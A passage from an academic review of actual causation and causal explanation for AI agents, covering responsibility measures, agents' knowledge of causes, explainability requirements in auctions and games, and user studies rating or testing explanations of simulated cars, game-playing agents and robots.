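The definition gives the right answer in these two stories, but not in every earlier one. If the assassin uses poison only because the antidote is already in the drink, the antidote still counts as a cause of the victim's survival. Because contingencies can contain only actions, we also can't hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed the bottle. If he and Suzy throw without reacting to each other, their throws count as a cause only together, even though only hers shattered the bottle.

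### Sharing responsibility

The same work adapts Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility to agents. For each cause and its contingency, let k be the number of actions in the two combined, and m the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. The agent's responsibility is the highest value of m/k.

This measure rewards an agent for being more determined. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only once has a responsibility of 1. One who would have tried again has a responsibility of 1/2, because the second attempt adds an action to the contingency. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore leave the agent's own contingency actions out of k, which gives both assassins a score of 1. They also replace the highest value with a weighted average over all causes and contingencies,

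Σ b·(m/k) / Σ b,

where the weights b determine how much each combination counts. An agent's score can then reflect how many of the causes it took part in.

To see how often the definitions disagree, they simulated a card game between two teams of two. In each round the players bid for a prize card, and the team with the higher total bid wins it. For each game length from four to eight rounds, they took 50 games that one team had failed to win and searched that team's actions for causes of the failure. They considered only causes and contingencies with up to four actions in total.

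In the six-round games, the team's two players took 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, the modified definition treated two or more of these actions as parts of causes even though counterfactual eligibility places them in the contingency, and the but-for definition did this with three or more. The modified definition also typically found at least 13 causes, four or more of which violated the minimality property.

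The largest total change in the players' responsibility in any game after correcting these violations ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. Some scores were much less sensitive. For example, under Chockler and Halpern's measure, correcting for minimality changed the scores in only 1 of the 250 games.

The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, though it does not test whether people would agree with the two properties. It also relies on an exhaustive search and on knowing every agent's policy and all the noise. Someone investigating a real failure would rarely have this information.

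Researchers working on the situation calculus have mostly assumed that actions happen one at a time. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance extend this work to agents who act at the same time in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*.

### Knowing why

An agent may know that something happened without knowing what caused it. Khan and Lespérance say that an agent knows that an action caused an outcome if the action is a cause in every history that the agent considers possible. Suppose that the robot in the block example doesn't know whether block 1 was fragile at the start:

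| Block 1 at the start | Causes of its being broken |
|---|---|
| Not fragile | First drop; quenching block 1; picking it up; last drop |
| Fragile | First drop |

The first drop is a cause in both cases, so the robot knows that it was a cause. It also knows that quenching block 2 was not. It doesn't know whether the other three actions were causes.

But the reason the first drop is a cause depends on whether the block was fragile. If it was, this drop broke it, and if not, the drop only emptied the gripper. So the robot can know that an action was a cause without knowing how the outcome came about. The certain cause in the previous example has the same weakness, since moving to location 1 either made the robot vulnerable or only brought it closer to location 2. EX2 also allows a fact to be a cause for different reasons in different contexts.

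The robot can learn the rest by making an observation, even after the event. Suppose it knows that the glass blocks, and only those, were fragile at the start. It tests block 1 and finds that the block isn't glass. Only the first row of the table is then possible, so the robot knows all four causes. Khan and Lespérance prove more generally that a test reveals all the causes if every history that fits the result has the same causes as the actual one.

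The robot knew all its own actions from the start, so none of them could satisfy EX4. It was missing a fact about the block. For an agent trying to understand its own failure, the most informative answer may therefore be a fact about the circumstances in which it acted, rather than one of its actions.

Gathering information can be a cause. In another example, a thief goes to a bank, queues, watches a customer enter a PIN, leaves the queue, steals the customer's card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. The causes of the thief having the money are going to the bank, seeing the PIN, stealing the card and making the withdrawal. Seeing the PIN changes only what the thief knows, but it makes the withdrawal possible.

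*Reasoning about Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) extends this account to actions with uncertain results. An agent may then be unsure what its actions led to and which of them were causes, and it can again use observations to find out.

### Systems that reveal the causes

Designers can try to make sure in advance that agents will know the causes. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, define three requirements for a system. Each concerns an agent and an outcome, and applies every time the outcome happens:

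- **Internal causal explainability:** the agent knows the cause in terms of its own actions.
- **External causal explainability:** the agent knows the cause in terms of the other agents' actions.
- **Full causal explainability:** the agent knows the cause in terms of everyone's actions.

A cause here describes the smallest changes to the actions in question that would have prevented the outcome. To know the cause, an agent has to know what it is, not just that there is one, so the cause must be the same in every history that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Full explainability implies the other two kinds of explainability.

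Halpern and Pearl's conditions describe what to tell a listener who doesn't yet know the cause. Under these requirements, the system must instead have already given the agent enough information to work out the cause. A cause that meets them would therefore be trivial under EX4.

The main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at each step and the first bidder wins. Bidder 2 bids at the second step and bidder 1 at the third, so bidder 1 loses. Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at the first step, or at the second if the tie had been broken in their favor. But if the bids are secret, bidder 1 can't rule out that bidder 2 bid at the first step, which would have made a bid at the second too late. Bidder 1 therefore doesn't know the cause of the loss, even in terms of their own actions.

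Making all the bids public solves this but sacrifices privacy. Finkbeiner and colleagues also consider a compromise, in which the system announces when the first bid arrives but not who made it. They wrote a program that checks a model of a system against such requirements. These are its results for auctions with three to five bidders, where privacy means that bidder 1 never knows whether bidder 2 has bid at a given step:

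| Auction | Internal | External | Full | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bids | no | no | no | yes |
| Public bids | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Announcement of first bid | yes | no | no | yes |

With only two bidders, the announcement no longer protects privacy, because a bidder who hasn't bid can tell that the other one has. Each check took about ten seconds or less.

An agent can also know the external cause without knowing the internal one. Finkbeiner and colleagues consider a game of rock, paper, scissors in which players learn only the result. A player who loses with rock can infer that the opponent chose paper, so the game meets all three requirements. A variant adds a well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. In this version, a player who loses with rock can't tell whether the opponent chose paper or the well. They still know which of the opponent's moves would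 have prevented the loss, but not which of their own would have.

This makes internal explainability a strict requirement. The player can work out that playing paper would have avoided the loss in either case, by drawing with paper or beating the well. The variant still fails the requirement because playing scissors would have helped against paper but not against the well, so the complete cause differs between the two cases. A player who only wants to know how to avoid losing doesn't need the complete cause.

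## What people make of these explanations

Experiments are needed to find out whether a passenger or a losing bidder finds an explanation helpful. Researchers have run several on causal explanations of what agents do, mostly with simulated cars, robots and computer games. Most compare whole systems, so if people prefer one system's explanations, the reason may be that those explanations cite real causes, or that they are longer or concern something more familiar. To test a criterion such as minimality, an experimenter would have to compare explanations that differ only in whether they meet it.

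### Ranking seven explanations

In their first study, Nashed and colleagues showed 189 people in the United States and Canada three short clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations by how well they felt each would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four came from Nashed and colleagues' method, one for each type of cause. The other three came from older heuristic methods, which pick out important-looking parts of the decision problem without testing whether they are causes. All seven had the form "The car did this because...".

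Taking the three clips together, people ranked the methods as follows:

| Place | Method | What the explanation cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tie) | Causal | Factors of the current state |
| 1 (tie) | Causal | Future states |
| 3 | Heuristic | Factors of the current state |
| 4 (tie) | Causal | Rewards |
| 4 (tie) | Causal | Transition probabilities |
| 6 | Heuristic | Rewards |
| 7 | Heuristic | Transition probabilities |

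People preferred causal explanations to heuristic ones for each type of information that both kinds of method can cite. But they preferred heuristic explanations that cited state factors to causal ones that cited rewards or probabilities, so what an explanation cites could matter more than how the system found it. The comparison may be a little unfair to two of the heuristic methods, which their inventors designed for other kinds of decision problem.

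Nashed and colleagues also ranked the types of information, and state factors came first, ahead of future states. However, they gave each type the rank of its best-placed explanation. State factors had two chances to do well because they had two explanations and future states had only one, so the tie in the table is the fairer comparison.

Nashed and colleagues illustrate why people preferred causal explanations by quoting two explanations of why a car moved to the right lane. The causal one includes the car's lane, the 2 seconds to a collision and the empty right lane, while the heuristic one includes only the car's lane.

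The heuristic explanation is true, and being in the left lane was probably a cause, since a car already in the right lane can't move into it. But anyone who has watched the clip already knows this, so the explanation fails non-triviality (EX4). In the causal explanation, only the time to a collision is new to the viewer.

Most people would surely choose the longer explanation, but this would be weak evidence about the criteria because the two explanations differ in length, completeness and novelty at once. A better test of minimality would compare the longer explanation with one that cites only the time to a collision.

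### Passengers and drivers

In their second study, Nashed and colleagues told some of the 199 participants that they were passengers with no control over the car, and the others that they were drivers who could press a key to take over. Everyone watched eight clips, each with a single explanation from the causal method, and rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation increased their trust, increased their understanding and was necessary.

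The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations that cited future states (p = 0.0053, against a threshold of 0.0125 for four comparisons). For explanations that cited rewards, p was 0.06. The test pooled all the ratings, although each person gave 24, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

If the difference is real, it fits Harding and colleagues' account better than Halpern and Pearl's. Passengers and drivers saw the same clips, so they presumably considered the same contexts possible, and Halpern and Pearl's conditions would give them the same explanations. But they faced different decisions, and in Harding and colleagues' account the decision a person faces affects how good an explanation is.

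Ratings of trust, understanding and necessity tended to rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.68 between trust and understanding, 0.64 between trust and necessity, and 0.69 between understanding and necessity. They were still distinct, because some explanations improved people's understanding without seeming necessary or increasing trust as much.

The necessity rating comes closest to measuring non-triviality, since someone who already knows why a car slowed down doesn't need an explanation. But participants rated each explanation as a whole, and Nashed and colleagues did not vary what participants knew beforehand.

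Drivers also said whether they would take over after seeing different explanations. They said they would least often after explanations that cited state factors, and generally most often after those that cited rewards. This doesn't make state factors the better choice, because a good explanation should make people more likely to take over if a car is driving dangerously.

### Predicting what the agent will do

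Ratings and rankings record what people think of an explanation. To find out what people learn from one, researchers often ask them to predict the agent's next action. Madumal and colleagues did this with 120 people who watched an agent play StarCraft II. They divided them evenly into four groups:

- The first saw abstract causal explanations.
- The second saw more detailed causal explanations, which included the agent's smallest individual actions.
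- The third learned only which relevant variable an action was likely to increase.
- The fourth saw no explanations.

After five clips with explanations, each person made eight predictions about new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. The average scores were 10.9, 10.2, 9.0 and 8.5 respectively. The abstract causal explanations produced significantly higher scores than the relevant variables (p = 0.034) and no explanations (p = 0.006), but the detailed ones did not.

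People also rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant variables, but their trust in the agent did not rise significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player, in which case higher trust would have been a mistake.

The detailed explanations described the game at a finer level than the abstract ones and did not just add unnecessary facts, so comparing the two does not test minimality. The difference between them was also too small to be significant. Madumal and colleagues' rule for shortening explanations removes nothing in their main example, so it could not have made a difference there.

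A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began by asking 30 people to write their own explanations of agents' behaviour. Their 240 explanations mostly mentioned a future action that depended on the current one. The researchers therefore added such actions to the causal explanations. For example, the original explanation for training a unit was that the agent wanted more units to destroy more of the enemy's. The new one added that the agent had fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training would let it attack.

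Another 90 people then tried three tasks. In the first two they predicted what the agent would do, and in the third they worked with the agent and chose their own next action. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | No explanation | Causal | Causal with future action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Building together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

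The original causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation only in the first task, which was most like the earlier study. The longer explanations were better than no explanation in all three tasks, but better than the original causal explanations only in the third. The value of the extra facts seems to have depended on the task, since knowing what the agent will do next is especially useful to someone who has to prepare for it.

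Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, tested causal graphs on eight experienced strategy-game players. The graphs showed how the numbers of different units affected one another. With a graph, the players correctly answered all eight questions about what would happen next, compared with four out of eight when they had Shapley values and could look back at earlier states. They also rated the graphs highly. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and too small for statistical comparisons. One player was puzzled by two types of unit that each reduced the number of the other, until the experimenter explained that this was a trade-off in what the agent could produce.

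Asking people for predictions before and after an explanation makes it easier to see what the explanation contributed. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation, marked any errors they found and predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with explanations from the new method than with explanations from two simpler methods or with none. Explanations by human experts did not lead to significantly different results.

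The better predictions show that people learned something useful from causal explanations. But because all these studies test whole systems, they don't show which property of the explanations was responsible.

### Shorter and longer explanations

Winikoff came closer to testing length by comparing full explanations with the shorter contrastive ones. The study covered a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Participants saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and at the end everyone compared the two kinds. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those that failed attention checks or were inconsistent.

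People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Those who had seen contrastive explanations trusted the systems more, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. They felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04), which could easily be chance.

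In two scenarios, people who had seen a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had seen no explanation. People preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one in these same two scenarios. Asking people which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to predict its effect on their confidence.

Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. In an earlier study, Kaptein and colleagues also found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, and they suggested that information people already knew may have put them off. This is only a guess, but it would support non-triviality if correct.

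The choice of foil may also have affected the preferences. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to throwing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped because this was true in both cases. Anyone who hadn't thought of throwing the pancake may have wanted this fact, so their preference for the full explanation doesn't necessarily mean that they liked longer explanations.

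Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) test the effect of explanation length most directly, in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*. They recruited 130 people and kept 127 after attention checks. Participants compared two explanations of why a program had scheduled two meetings for the afternoon and evening rather than for noon and the afternoon. The shorter explanation cited two people's preferences, and the longer one three or four people's.

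| Comparison | Found the shorter one easier to understand | Would give the shorter one to others |
|---|---|---|
| Two preferences or three | 64% | 64% |
| Two preferences or four | 81% | 78% |

The system that Rachmut and colleagues built can shorten explanations in a way that resembles EX3. It lists the largest costs of the alternative schedule and stops when they add up to at least the cost of the chosen schedule, because any further cost would be unnecessary. The resulting list is the shortest possible, which is stricter than EX3 requires, and the system uses a sum of costs, not the test for a weak cause, to decide what is unnecessary. The experiment measured which explanation people found easier, but not whether they understood the schedule better after reading it. Over a third of those who compared an explanation with two preferences to one with three did not find the shorter one easier.

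### Testing the criteria themselves

None of these experiments isolates minimality or non-triviality. An experiment with the delivery robot might do so, using participants who know the recharge rule and see the robot recharge.

- **Minimality:** One group hears that a service was due, and another hears that a service was due and the battery was low. Only the second explanation contains an unnecessary fact.
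- **Non-triviality:** Everyone first reads on the robot's display that the battery is low. One group then hears that a dock was near, and another hears that the battery was low and a dock was near. If Borner is right that known facts do little harm, the two explanations should work about equally well.
- **Causation in every context:** People hear only that the robot recharged "because the battery was low". If they conclude that a dock was near, Harding and colleagues are right that a fact can fail EX2 and still be a good explanation.

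The experimenter could then ask questions that have right answers, such as whether the robot would have recharged if its battery had been full. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study that used this kind of measure. Its 70 participants, about half of whom received no explanations, tried to identify what had caused an agent to fail.

Preferences can't replace such questions, because people who watch a clip of a car can't see how it makes decisions. They might like an explanation that cites the time to a collision even if the car's policy didn't use that time.

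Correct predictions are better evidence, but they don't guarantee a correct explanation either. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say their graphs are meant to match an agent's behaviour, not to recover its internal reasoning. If the delivery robot checks the maintenance calendar first and its owner believes it has its original program, the owner will predict every recharge correctly but will sometimes be wrong about the causes.
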